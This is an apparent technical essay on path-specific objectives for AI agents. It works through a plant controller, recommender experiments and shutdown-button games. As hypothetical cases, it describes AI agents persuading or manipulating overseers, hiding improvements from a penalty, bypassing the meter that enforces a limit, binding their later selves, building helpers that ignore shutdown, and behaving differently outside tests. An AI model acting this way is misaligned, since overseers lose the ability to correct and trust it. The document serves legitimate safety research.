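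The designers then install the controller in the plant and let it write its own reports. The first controller keeps improving the process. The second starts to persuade, which raises the chance of a lax limit to 0.9. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The proof about the score is still correct, but it concerns a goal that the second controller doesn't have.

Letting the controller write persuasive reports in the simulator would help. A controller that wanted a lax limit would then persuade the overseer and score only 9, so training would favor one that improved the process instead. But this works only for the kinds of influence the simulator includes. If the controller later gains the power to choose who attends the overseer's safety meetings, nothing in its training will have discouraged it from filling them with optimists.

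Designers can apply a version of the second check to the trained controller. They show it two simulated overseers who are in the same state and have set the same limit, but differ in how easily reports sway them, and give it enough information to tell them apart. If it writes different reports to the two, it may have learned to exploit the difference. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that did this, behaving harmfully much more often with susceptible users. But a controller that flatters every overseer would pass this check, so designers also need to compare its reports with plain ones.

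Good behaviour in tests gives only statistical assurance. If the controller never tries to persuade its overseers in 3,000 independent tests, the designers can be 95% confident that it would try less than about once in 1,000 such situations. At that rate, a controller that makes 50 decisions a day could still try about once every 20 days. The figure also applies only to situations like those tested, and a controller that could recognise a test might behave differently outside it.

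### Overseers who change without any incentive

Now suppose the score is correct and the controller has learned to pursue it. If a better process impresses the overseer, the path-specific scores stay the same, because they use the limit that would have followed plain reports. Improving the process still scores 14 and is still the best action. But the real chance of a lax limit rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the real expected output rises to 19.

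The controller has no incentive to change the overseer and would make the same choice if she paid no attention to the process, but she changes anyway. Whether this is harmful depends on what she has learned. If the improvement also made the reactors safer, she may be right to relax the limit. If it only reduced the number of misshapen pellets, she has wrongly taken a good yield as a sign of safety, and the plant now runs under a limit she would not have chosen had she understood this.

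Carey's term for this kind of effect is an "impact incentive", which is introduced alongside the instrumental control incentive in the extended version of *Agent Incentives* in his thesis. An impact incentive is an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps the agent gain utility or is only a side effect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues chose their similarly broad definition because they wanted a more cautious standard.

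Impact is much harder to rule out from a graph. It is possible whenever the action can affect both the overseer and the utility, even by completely separate routes. Every graph that permits an instrumental control incentive meets this condition, and so do many other graphs. In the real plant, the designers could be certain of excluding impact only if nothing the controller did ever reached the overseer, and then she couldn't supervise it.

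They can, however, measure the total effect on the overseer because, unlike the path-specific score, it compares two situations that a trial can create. Suppose a company installs the controller at 50 randomly chosen plants and keeps plain reporting, with no other changes, at another 50. If the chance of lax limits is 0.6 with the controller and 0.1 with plain reporting, about 30 plants in the first group and five in the second will have lax limits, a difference far too large to be due to luck. To find out how much of this difference comes from the reports, the company could replace the controller's own reports with standard ones at half the plants in the first group.

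A designer could also set a ceiling on the total effect and use a verifier to check that the controller stays under it. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the ceiling would be a specification about the world model, so the proof would be only as good as the model of how overseers respond to a changing plant. The controller in this example would fail with a ceiling of 0.2, even though it passes every check for incentives.

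Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which the content that most interests a user, given their present views, also happens to radicalise them. A recommender that only matches content to those views will radicalise the user, even though the change does not help it meet its objective. They call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and consider them an important subject for future research.

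### Drift in a simulated recommender

The recommender experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how much influence can remain after designers remove the incentive for it. It used a simulator that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike published in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulator draws users, choosing loyal types more often, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. The user's interest in that type sets the probability of a click.

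Users who click then become more loyal, so they appear more often. All users who see an article type also become slightly more interested in it, whether or not they click. Interest has an update rate of 0.003, a tenth of the 0.03 rate for loyalty.

Over 2,000 steps, each network adjusts its parameters after every batch of recommendations to predict users' interests better. Every ten steps, the simulator also copies the most successful networks over the least successful. This selection can favour networks that have made their users more predictable, since such users are easier to serve later. Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the selection step, judging each network on the clicks it would have earned if users had the preferences assumed by the baseline.

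The researchers measured drift as the distance between users' starting preferences and their current ones. In the 100 runs, all three baselines reduced this drift without a noticeable loss of accuracy, so worse performance doesn't explain the reduction. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as under ordinary selection, as intended.

But users' preferences drifted under every baseline, even when a program picked articles at random. Accurate recommendations cause faster drift than random ones because they show users the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that this environment isn't stable, so removing the incentive is not enough to make the recommender safe.

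The experiment also included "context swapping", a method from Krueger and colleagues. It moves each recommender to a different population of users at every step, so the recommender doesn't immediately benefit from changes it caused. Each recommender returns to the same population after a fixed number of steps, so the incentive to change users weakens but doesn't disappear.

Context swapping looked effective early in training, but drift was low then because the constant changes slowed the networks' learning. Over time, the variety of users made the recommendations more accurate, which eventually caused more drift. A checker who stopped the experiment early would have wrongly concluded that context swapping worked.

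This result is a reason not to use drift as a direct measure of incentive. A recommender can cause little drift because it is incompetent, or a lot because it is good at its job. The comparison with random recommendations shows how much users change without any learning, and the comparison with ordinary selection shows how much the incentive adds. Neither shows whether the remaining change is harmful. Farquhar and colleagues could give their ice-cream agent a hidden penalty for barging, but they had no equivalent here because they don't claim to know which preferences users ought to develop.

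### Penalising departures from natural change

Designers can add a penalty to reduce the remaining influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that a recommender prevented from reasoning about manipulation can still influence users in systematically undesirable ways. They propose predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences, and penalising changes that differ too much from a set of "safe shifts".

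One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the user's "natural" shift, which is how their preferences would have developed without the recommender. Ideally, the researchers would model this shift with a user who had access to all content and could process it without help. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use a user who receives random recommendations. Their list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete, so a recommender that departs far from it needs further investigation but is not necessarily harmful.

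A user's preferences u and an item x are both lists of numbers, and the user's engagement with the item is their product, x·u. The penalised recommender maximises the expected sum, over all steps, of

x·u(actual) + x·u(initial) + x·u(natural).

Here x is the item the user actually chooses. The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two are the engagement the same item would have produced if the user had never changed and if the user had changed naturally. If the recommender has given the user a taste for items they would otherwise have disliked, the last two terms fall.

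The team tested this on simulated users whose preferences shifted partly towards the content they expected to see. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage, so a far-sighted recommender could gain by moving people towards those preferences. When trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty, a far-sighted recommender did so. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only immediate engagement, caused a smaller shift of the same kind. Under random recommendations, users' preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

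| Recommender | Engagement, actual preferences | Engagement, initial preferences | Engagement, natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

The penalty reduced the far-sighted recommender's actual engagement by about 30%, a reduction the researchers describe as slight. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but partly because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The preferences themselves are better evidence, and they stayed visibly closer to users' initial and natural ones.

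These figures assume exact knowledge of how users change. In practice, designers would have to learn this from records of past behaviour, so the researchers also trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. This model ranked the far-sighted recommenders correctly, with and without the penalty. A penalised recommender trained entirely inside the learned model achieved a true sum of 15.52, almost as good as one trained on the simulated users themselves.

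However, the learned model overestimated how much users with natural preferences would have engaged with the manipulative recommender's items, giving a value of 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. A checker could still have used the estimates to pick the better of two recommenders, but one who rejected only recommenders with negative values would have approved the manipulative one.

The method also needs a correct account of how people choose items given their preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found that their estimates held up reasonably well when this account was somewhat wrong, but acknowledge that real people have more complicated preferences than the simulated users. They also designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, which would not happen in every real setting.

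The penalty also gives a recommender an instrumental control incentive over the user's preferences. The item x depends on what the user really prefers at the time, so the recommender can raise the second and third terms by keeping those preferences close to the initial and natural ones. The researchers recognise part of this problem. They say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences static, and they combine several measures to hedge against the faults of each.

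A similar penalty in the plant could counteract the path-specific objective. Suppose the designers subtract λ times the rise in the chance of a lax limit. Improving the process raises that chance by 0.5, so it scores 14 − 0.5λ. If λ is more than 6, the controller does better by reporting plainly and leaving the process alone, which scores 11. Suppose the controller can also hide the improvement from the overseer but loses 0.5 units by doing so. Improving in secret then scores 13.5, which is more than improving openly scores when λ exceeds 1, so the penalty would give the controller a reason to hide the improvement.

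The designers could avoid this by leaving the penalty out of training and using the predicted effect on the overseer only to accept or reject finished controllers. Choosing once among five controllers selects far less strongly for influencing her opinion than millions of training updates would. But if the designers kept retraining until a controller passed, they would be selecting for a small effect on her, and a controller that hid its work would again have an advantage.

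## What the agent loses in usefulness

An agent can pass every check for influence on its overseer and still do its job badly. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. A path-specific objective removes the motive to influence the press but makes the agent somewhat less competent.

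Some of that loss is deliberate. In the plant, persuasion would have produced 17 units a day and improving the process produces 14. The agent could only have gained the other 3 units by changing the overseer, so the designers meant to give them up. Farquhar and colleagues say the low return in their ice-cream example "is not a mistake", because the reward never covered everything the designers care about. But the agent also plans using assumptions about the overseer that may be false, and this can lose output that the designers didn't mean to give up.

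### Planning for the wrong overseer

Suppose the baseline puts the chance of a lax limit at 0.5 when it is really 0.1. Improving the process then scores 18 and building spare capacity scores 18.5, so the controller builds. Its real output is 9.3, where improving the process would have given 14. This is 7.7 units less than it would have produced by persuading the overseer. Leaving the overseer alone accounts for 3 of those units, and the other 4.7 are wasted because the baseline is wrong.

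An error in the assumed chance lowers the agent's score only if it moves the estimate across 6/13, the point where the two actions score the same. If the true chance is 0.1, the agent loses nothing by assuming 0.45 but loses the full 4.7 by assuming 0.47. In general, if the true chance is q and the assumed chance is on the other side of 6/13, the loss is |6 − 13q|. Designers can calculate such switching points in advance and collect more data where their estimate is close to a switching point.

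Even a perfect forecast of what follows plain reporting can leave some waste. Suppose, as before, that a better process impresses the overseer and raises the real chance of a lax limit to 0.6. If the controller also built spare capacity, it would produce 10 units under a strict limit and 33 under a lax one. Its expected output would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 33 = 23.8 units, against 19 for improving the process alone. But the calculation still uses the 0.1 chance forecast for plain reporting, which gives 12.3 for the combination and 14 for improvement alone, so the controller doesn't build. It was going to improve the process anyway, so it could have had the extra 4.8 units without manipulating anyone. However, an objective that counted the overseer's reaction here would also reward the controller for seeking it.

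False assumptions can lead an agent to accept bad bets as well as waste output. Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) considers an agent that treats the pressing of a button as unrelated to whether anyone intends to press it, which lets other parties exploit it by offering such bets. In the plant, a trader who sees the overseer drafting a strict limit could charge the controller 4 units for a contract that pays 10 if the limit turns out lax. A controller that still assumes a 0.5 chance of a lax limit values the contract at 5 and buys it.

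Taylor's other problem is about safety. The agent plans for a world in which people push the button and it fails to go down. They would then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, so the agent prefers a policy that prevents this, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. The assumption removes the motive to influence the button but creates a motive to influence what people do when it fails. Something similar could happen in the plant if the designers put only the overseer in Z. A controller that overheats the reactors assumes that she won't react, but it still accounts for the shift engineers, who might cut the power, so it would gain by reassuring them.

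Other shutdown proposals run into the same difficulty. A forum post also called *The Shutdown Problem* proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. One commenter objects that such an agent would have to take seriously situations in which people left it running despite its egregiously bad actions, and expects plans based on such implausible situations to be strange. A baseline close to the agent's normal behaviour reduces this risk, because the assumed overseer then has less to overlook.

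### A coin that the agent has already seen

A simple example of useful evidence going to waste comes from the discussion of Taylor and Olah's rule, which takes the default from the agent's own behaviour. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, someone presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and the wrong product is worth nothing.

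The agent should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which would average 2.5. But under the rule, the chance of a press is one half whatever the coin shows. Making a paperclip then scores 1.5 and making a staple scores 1, so the agent always makes paperclips, and its real average is 1.5.

One reply in the discussion was that the agent is doing what its designers asked. They wanted it to ignore effects through the button, and the coin matters only through the button. The person who raised the example answered that designers should want an agent that responds to events that predict the press but still doesn't try to influence it. For instance, if people are visibly reaching for the button, the agent could start winding down its work to limit further damage.

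The answer is right about what designers should want, because the agent didn't cause the coin to land heads. Using the coin to predict the button gives it no reason to interfere with either. Whether a path-specific agent wastes the evidence depends on its baseline:

| Assumed state of the button | Product on heads | Product on tails | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed half the time, whatever the coin shows | Paperclip | Paperclip | 1.5 |
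| Frozen as it is now, unpressed | Staple | Staple | 1 |
| Forecast from everything the agent has seen | Paperclip | Staple | 2.5 |

The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues belongs in the last row because it starts from the actual state of the world at each decision, and that state includes the coin. The objection therefore applies to Taylor and Olah's rule and to frozen baselines, but not to every path-specific objective.

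### Ten steps and a button

A longer game shows how much an agent can lose when it also has to account for its own effect on the button. At each of ten steps, the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the shutdown button or destroy it. A human presses the button once there are eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. If nobody ever presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips. If someone does, its utility is the number of steps it spends shut down.

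Taylor first suggested that the agent should make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shut down. With an assumed one-half chance of a button press, this scores 5. The agent could instead make eight paperclips and look at the button, then shut down for the last two steps if it is pressed and make two more paperclips if it isn't. This scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so Taylor's suggestion isn't a best response to its own effect on the button.

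Stuart Armstrong corrected the solution. Let p be the assumed chance of a press after the eighth paperclip. The two policies that matter are to keep producing unless the button is pressed, and to shut down at once:

Keep producing: 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p

Shut down at once: 10p

The two policies both score 50/9, or about 5.6, when p = 5/9. Only the policy of producing leads to a press, so the agent has to choose it with probability 5/9 and shut down at once with probability 4/9.

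The real result is much worse. When the agent produces paperclips, the human presses the button after eight, and the agent gets 2 for the remaining steps. When it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button and it gets nothing. Its expected utility is therefore 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, or about 1.1. An agent that assumed nobody would press the button, but updated when it saw the press, would get 2.

Making seven paperclips and stopping would earn 7 without touching the button. But at p = 5/9 it scores only 43/9, about 4.8, because its advantage comes from keeping the button unpressed. Whether the agent should have this option depends on why the human presses the button. If the human thinks eight paperclips are too many, an agent that stops at seven is doing what the human wants. If the human wants to inspect any agent that has made eight, stopping at seven avoids the inspection. In both cases the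 gain comes through the button, so the rule excludes it.

Looking at the button was valuable in this game because the agent was unsure whether anyone would press it. An agent certain that the button will stay unpressed wouldn't watch it, and the plant controller can lose its reason to check the limit in the same way. If the limit has a 0.1 chance of being lax and the controller can check it before acting, it can improve the process on strict days and build on lax ones, for an expected 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 30 = 14.7 units. Checking is then worth 0.7 units. If the baseline treats either limit as certain, checking is worth nothing, and the controller won't check if doing so lowers its reward at all. It may then miss a change that the overseer expected it to follow.

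### Work that depends on a human response

In the recommender experiment, a path-specific objective caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. That is encouraging for recommenders, but many useful tasks depend on how a person responds to the agent, and the system in the experiment never had to ask a user anything or explain itself.

Suppose only the overseer knows whether a customer wants fine or coarse pellets. The right grade is worth 14 and the wrong one 10, so guessing yields 12 on average. Asking takes time worth 0.5, so it would yield 13.5. But if her reply counts as part of the human state, the calculation uses what she would have said under the default, where nobody asked her. Asking then scores 12 − 0.5 = 11.5, so the controller guesses.

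Explaining a plan fares no better. Like the honest safety tests, it costs effort and earns nothing through what the overseer learns.

Winning approval on the merits is harder still, because which plans are worth proposing also depends on how likely the overseer is to approve them. Suppose the controller can propose a bold plan, which yields 25 if approved, or a careful one, which yields 20. Without approval, either yields 10. The overseer would approve the bold plan a tenth of the time and the careful plan nine times in ten, so their true expected values are 11.5 and 19. Now suppose the baseline assigns both plans an approval rate of one half, the rate for the routine requests that the default would have made. The bold plan then scores 17.5 and the careful one 15, so the controller submits the plan that the overseer will probably refuse and loses 7.5 units of expected value. If the default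 would have made no request at all, both plans score 10, and the objective gives no basis for choosing the careful one.

The objective removes the agent's incentive to win approval by flattery, but also its incentive to produce plans that deserve approval. Designers could restore some of the second incentive by letting the agent learn which plans the overseer has approved in the past and scoring new plans by their similarity to those. This uses the overseer's judgement without rewarding the agent for changing it, but it works only for plans similar to ones she has already seen.

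### Keeping the overseer informed and in control

The objective gives the controller no reason to keep the overseer informed, as the failing pump showed, and her power to intervene also needs separate protection. By Proposition 1, the objective removes the incentive to influence the limit, but the controller may still have an incentive to influence how much the limit constrains production. Suppose the controller can improve the process and route product around the meter that enforces the limit, producing 23 units whatever the limit is. With the limit held at the value it would have if the controller reported plainly, this scores 23, while improving the process honestly scores 14.

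A penalty for disobedience can fix this. If exceeding a strict limit subtracts k units from the score, the bypass scores 23 − 0.9k, which is below 14 once k is above 10. The penalty works because the limit is strict nine times in ten in the calculation. If the limit were certain to be lax in the baseline, the penalty would never apply, and the controller would have no reason to keep the meter working.

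*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares two older proposals that differ in the same way. Under utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues studied, the agent plans as if a shutdown instruction can't come, so it may build helper programs that won't stop when told to. Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt classify as a path-specific objective, sums the agent's scores in two worlds, one where the instruction comes and one where it doesn't, so the agent prepares for both. But they point out that causal indifference still doesn't motivate the agent to inform the human properly.

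In one example, a human operator wants to shut the system down half the time. She asks for a shutdown exactly when she wants one, unless the agent manipulates her, in which case she may fail to ask. Manipulating her also earns the agent an extra reward that doesn't depend on her request. Causal indifference holds the request fixed, so the agent manipulates her to collect that reward. Her utility is −4 whenever she fails to request a shutdown she wanted, and it averages −1/4, which is no better than shutting the system down.

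Carey and Everitt propose three requirements that together prevent such harm. They also underlie the guarantee for shutdown games in Carey's thesis. Let V be the value to the human and V(stop) the value if the system shuts down:

- Obedience: the system shuts down with certainty under an intervention that makes the human request it.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever E[V | what she knows] < E[V(stop) | what she knows].
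- Caution: E[V(stop)] ≥ 0, so the system hasn't made itself too dangerous to switch off.

In the proof, the human asks for a shutdown, and gets it, whenever continuing looks worse than stopping given what she knows. The outcome is therefore at least as good on average as always stopping, which caution ensures has a value of at least zero. Carey and Everitt then propose an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward subject to all three requirements. Because the vigilance requirement is separate from the reward, it can rule out misleading the human even when the reward does not depend on what she believes.

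Vigilance doesn't require the overseer to know everything the controller knows, though. Suppose a pump is failing on one day in a hundred. Running the plant is worth 10 to her on a normal day and −100 on a day when the pump is failing, and stopping it is worth nothing. If the controller never mentions pumps, running is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 on average. She lets the plant run every day and still counts as vigilant, because vigilance is defined relative to what she knows. With a warning she would stop on the bad days and average 9.9. Designers who want the warning need a stronger requirement, under which her decision is judged by what the controller knows.

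Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their algorithm is hard to use. Vigilance and caution are defined by what is truly good for the human, and designers who could write that down could have the agent maximise it directly. The human must also be vigilant with certainty. They prove that if the human is ever not vigilant, or the agent could ever disobey, then for some values the human might have, the agent leaves them worse off than a shutdown would. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human or an agent trained to describe its plan's consequences, but leave open whether these are close enough.

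The requirement would also allow some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the total effect was good. The agent could even manipulate the human into being vigilant. In the plant, a controller might keep its overseer alert with frightening reports, which would satisfy the requirement but distort her view of the plant.

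### What each remedy brings back

The designers can let the controller ask questions by cutting fewer arrows. They leave the overseer's knowledge in Z but treat her replies as part of the robust state. The calculation then holds her knowledge at its default value and counts the effects of replies based on it, so asking about the pellets scores 13.5. However, this permits a path from the action through her reply to the utility, so by the path criterion the controller can have an incentive to control the reply. It gains only from an accurate answer when it asks about pellet size, but if it asks whether it may exceed the limit today, it gains from a yes and can word the question to get one. Designers could allow questions of fact and keep requests for permission in Z, although a leading question can look like a factual one.

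Updating the baseline on events that the agent did not cause can recover evidence such as the coin. One suggestion in the discussion of Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* is that the agent condition on all its past actions and observations and ignore only what its present choice would reveal about the button. It would then start watching the button once it had done something that might lead to a press. A reply points out that this still requires assuming a policy for the rest of the game, because whether the button is pressed may depend on later actions.

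In the plant example, a regulator's notice that a lax limit is likely might raise the baseline's assumed chance of one to 0.9. The controller would then build spare capacity and produce 27.7 units instead of 22. This is safe if the notice arrived before the action that the designers are scoring. But if they score several months together and let future notices change the assumed limit, the controller gains by lobbying the regulator, which influences the overseer through someone the designers left out of Z.

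Designers can also reward communication separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes five separate rewards, weighted so that each takes priority over those after it: deference to humans, preserving access to the off switch, truthful reporting, limited side effects and the task itself. The proofs assume that designers can measure each of these accurately. For truthfulness, the paper suggests checking statements against retrieved facts. It reports that truthfulness probes and measures of side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), but says that agents working for hours with tools will need richer training data.

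Ranking truthfulness above the task stops the plant controller from lying to increase output, but doesn't make it mention the pump. If the reward penalizes errors, a controller that reports nothing gets a perfect score. If it counts accurate statements, the controller can fill its reports with true remarks about pallets. Rewarding the overseer's approval of the reports would encourage relevance but, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found with MONA, would leave an incentive to control the approval itself. The designers could test the overseer on the state of the plant and reward the controller for her correct answers. That deliberately restores an incentive to change her beliefs, and the controller would teach her whatever the test covered.

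*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) takes a different approach, in which the agent has an incentive to accept correction because it accounts for the possibility that its estimate of utility may be wrong. Suppose the plant controller estimates that running the reactors hot is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20, and that the overseer can tell which if it shows her the readings. Running hot without asking is worth −5 on average, and not running hot is worth 0. Showing her the readings and doing as she says is worth 5 on average, so the controller has an incentive to keep her informed and able to stop it.

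An agent that benefits from its overseer's answers again cares about effects that flow through her. Carey and Everitt describe an operator with three possible preferences, whose reports an agent can distort. An agent that leaves the operator alone and follows the instruction gives the operator an expected utility of +2/3, whichever account of the distortion is true. An agent that is confident it knows how the distortion works can do slightly better by manipulating the operator and then decoding the answer, but if it is wrong, the operator's expected utility is −2/3.

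## Whether the objective survives updates and successors

Designers who reset the assumed human state at every decision in effect give the agent a new objective each time. January's controller scores the coming months using the limit in force in January, while February's uses the limit in force in February. If the overseer changes the limit in between, the two controllers would choose different actions for February, and January's controller acts first.

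*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* gives a test for this kind of disagreement. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Such an agent is vulnerable to a "money pump", in which it loses reward to its environment and gets nothing in return.

### A controller that disagrees with its later self

Suppose the designers freeze the overseer at her present state and the limit is strict in January. The controller improves the process, which impresses her, so the real chance of a lax limit in February is 0.6. In February, the controller improves the process again if the limit is strict, but builds spare capacity if it is lax, because that yields 30 units instead of 23.

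January's controller assumes a strict limit in February too, so it values improving the process at 13 and building at 7. If it correctly predicts what February's controller will do, it expects 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 7 = 9.4 units from February. By giving up 1 unit in January, it can send the construction crew away for the month, so that February's controller can only improve the process. This raises its score for the two months from 13 + 9.4 = 22.4 to 12 + 13 = 25. But February's real expected output falls from 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 30 = 23.2 to 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 23 = 19.

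January's controller could get the same 25 by spending the unit on alarming reports that keep the limit strict, because February's controller would then choose to improve the process. January's controller therefore has a reason to influence the overseer after all, to control its own later decision.

Whether the agent acts on that reason depends on how it predicts the later decision. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that consider time inconsistency from agents that ignore it. Both kinds judge the future by their current reward function. The first kind expects its later selves to follow whatever reward function they have by then, while the second plans as if it would choose all the later actions under its current function.

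In one version of their grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent is wrongly rewarded for gathering rocks until it walks past the user, who corrects the reward function. An agent that takes this change into account avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the change makes no effort to avoid her, so she corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues show that an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function does not directly affect the rest of the world and its rewards depend only on the state of the world. If the function also carries no information about how the world will develop, a considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for the function is to preserve it. They warn that these assumptions can fail. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

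Farquhar and colleagues' formula works like the ignoring kind, because later decisions in its second simulation respond to the recorded limits. In January's calculation, the February limit is strict, so February's controller improves the process anyway. Neither the crew nor the alarming reports are therefore worth paying for. If those later decisions used the real limit, the incentives to pay for both would return.

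An agent that ignores the inconsistency wastes some work. In the grid, it may push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think that whether to ignore the inconsistency depends on which matters more, that protection or the user's freedom to change the function. Designers may also make this choice without noticing, because earlier analyses of two standard learning algorithms suggest that some variants of SARSA take the inconsistency into account by default, while Q-learning may ignore it.

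Resetting a baseline doesn't always cause inconsistency. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* examines penalties for side effects and attributes their inconsistency to a search over the agent's possible policies inside the penalty. Without that search, such penalties are more or less consistent. The plant's problem arises instead because the two controllers assume different limits.

### Fixing today's estimate for good

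An agent could also disagree with its later self about what counts as evidence. In the discussion of *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a commenter objected that updating the assumed chance of a button press on new evidence isn't reflectively stable, meaning that the agent's own objective would give it a reason to replace its decision rule. The agent models the button as independent of everything except its current estimate, so it may want to become an agent that never changes that estimate.

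Suppose that in one year in ten, the plant's regulator issues a notice in June that raises the chance of a lax limit from 0.1 to 0.9. After the notice, building spare capacity is worth 5.7 units more than improving the process. But if January's controller treats the limit as an independent draw with a 0.1 chance of being lax, it calculates that building after the notice yields 9.3 units and improving the process yields 14, so revising the estimate would lose 4.7 units. It would give up as much as 0.47 units a year to rewrite itself so that its estimate never changed. The plant would then lose 5.7 units in every year with a notice.

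The worry doesn't apply if the calculation removes only the controller's own influence and keeps the connection between the notice and the limit. A policy baseline can do this when both simulations use the same noise, because the notice then arrives in the same runs in which the recorded limit is likely to be lax. January's controller can calculate that building is the better choice in those runs, so it has an incentive to let its later self respond to the notice.

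The worry also does not apply if the agent cannot bind its later self. This is a weaker safeguard, because the designers would have to block every way of doing so, including the agent writing a new program to take over the job.

Keeping the connection doesn't work for evidence that the controller creates. If the overseer relaxes the limit because the controller has improved the process, the change helps predict later limits, but it is also the influence the designers wanted to exclude. For changes like this, stability depends on the controller planning as if its later decisions would follow the recorded limits.

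### Paying the agent to accept a change

The objective must also survive changes the overseers make on purpose, such as replacing the agent's goal or shutting it down. An early idea was to compensate the agent for such changes. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. Because the threat may only lead the system to take control of the explosives or the person, Armstrong looks for a way to make it indifferent to the detonation.

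Soares and colleagues show how exact the compensation has to be. Suppose the plant's overseer is equally likely to press a shutdown button or leave it alone. The controller gets 14 if she leaves it alone and c if she presses it. At a cost of 1 unit of output if the plant keeps running, the controller can reduce the chance of a press to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9:

Leave her alone: 0.5 × 14 + 0.5c

Discourage a press: 0.9 × 13 + 0.1c

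Provoke a press: 0.1 × 13 + 0.9c

The controller does better by discouraging her than by leaving her alone when c is below 11.75, and better by provoking her when c is above 14.25. As the controller loses less by manipulating her, both thresholds approach 14, which is what it would earn by running. Soares and colleagues prove that for any manipulation of this kind, some reward is low enough, or high enough, to make it worthwhile. In their simple example, they set the reward equal to the maximum utility available if nobody presses the button. They also assume that the designers can write a utility function for safe shutdown, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

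The same idea can apply to a change of goal. One aim of Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) is to change an agent's reward function seamlessly, with the agent acting as if it did not expect the change.

The timing of the designers' calculation of the compensating reward matters. In a simple version that *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines, the agent receives the reward it would have expected from the point at which it reaches the button. It may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button, or by turning itself into an agent that has no button. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

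*Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a companion post to a paper by Rubi Hudson, also objects that utility indifference strongly rewards an agent for manipulating its own beliefs. In the plant, a controller that came to believe it would produce 100 units by running would receive a reward of 100 for shutting down.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), designers draw two diagrams instead of compensating the agent with extra reward. One diagram describes the world in which the system learns, and the other describes the world in which it plans, which they deliberately make different from the real one. The agent finds the action that maximises expected utility in the planning world, then takes that action in the real world. One of Holtman's designs gives people an input terminal for improving the reward function while suppressing the agent's incentive to manipulate that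 process.

A path-specific objective can fit this description, with the assumed overseer as part of the planning world. Holtman treats the diagrams as specifications of an agent rather than theories about the world, so a controller whose behaviour departs from its diagram fails to meet its specification. The safety argument therefore assumes that the real system plans as specified in the diagram, which designers can arrange more easily in a planning program than in a trained network.

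### Helpers that nobody made indifferent

Soares and colleagues also want an agent to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands. Indifference doesn't ensure this. Suppose the plant controller writes a scheduling program to help it. A program that checks the limit every day scores 0.5 units lower on the controller's objective than one that reads the limit only once. The controller's calculation uses a frozen overseer, so the limit never changes in it and both programs produce the same output. The controller therefore writes the program that reads the limit once. If the overseer later lowers the limit, that program keeps using the old one, even though the controller itself complies.

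A helper could also persuade the overseer. Suppose the controller can either use a ready-made program that someone trained on ordinary output, which will write persuasive reports, or train a program that improves the process, which lowers the score by 6. With all effects through the overseer left out, the persuasive program scores 9 and the other scores 14 − 6 = 8. The controller picks the persuasive program because it needs no further training, even though the persuasion adds nothing to the score. If the designers had cut only the arrow from the controller's actions to the overseer and classed helpers as part of the plant, the persuasive program would score 17.

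Resetting the baseline makes this worse once the helper is running. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that when the inaction baseline is reset at each step, a subagent completely undermines any penalty for side effects. In the plant, the new baseline would include the helper's reports, just as it included the weekly bulletins.

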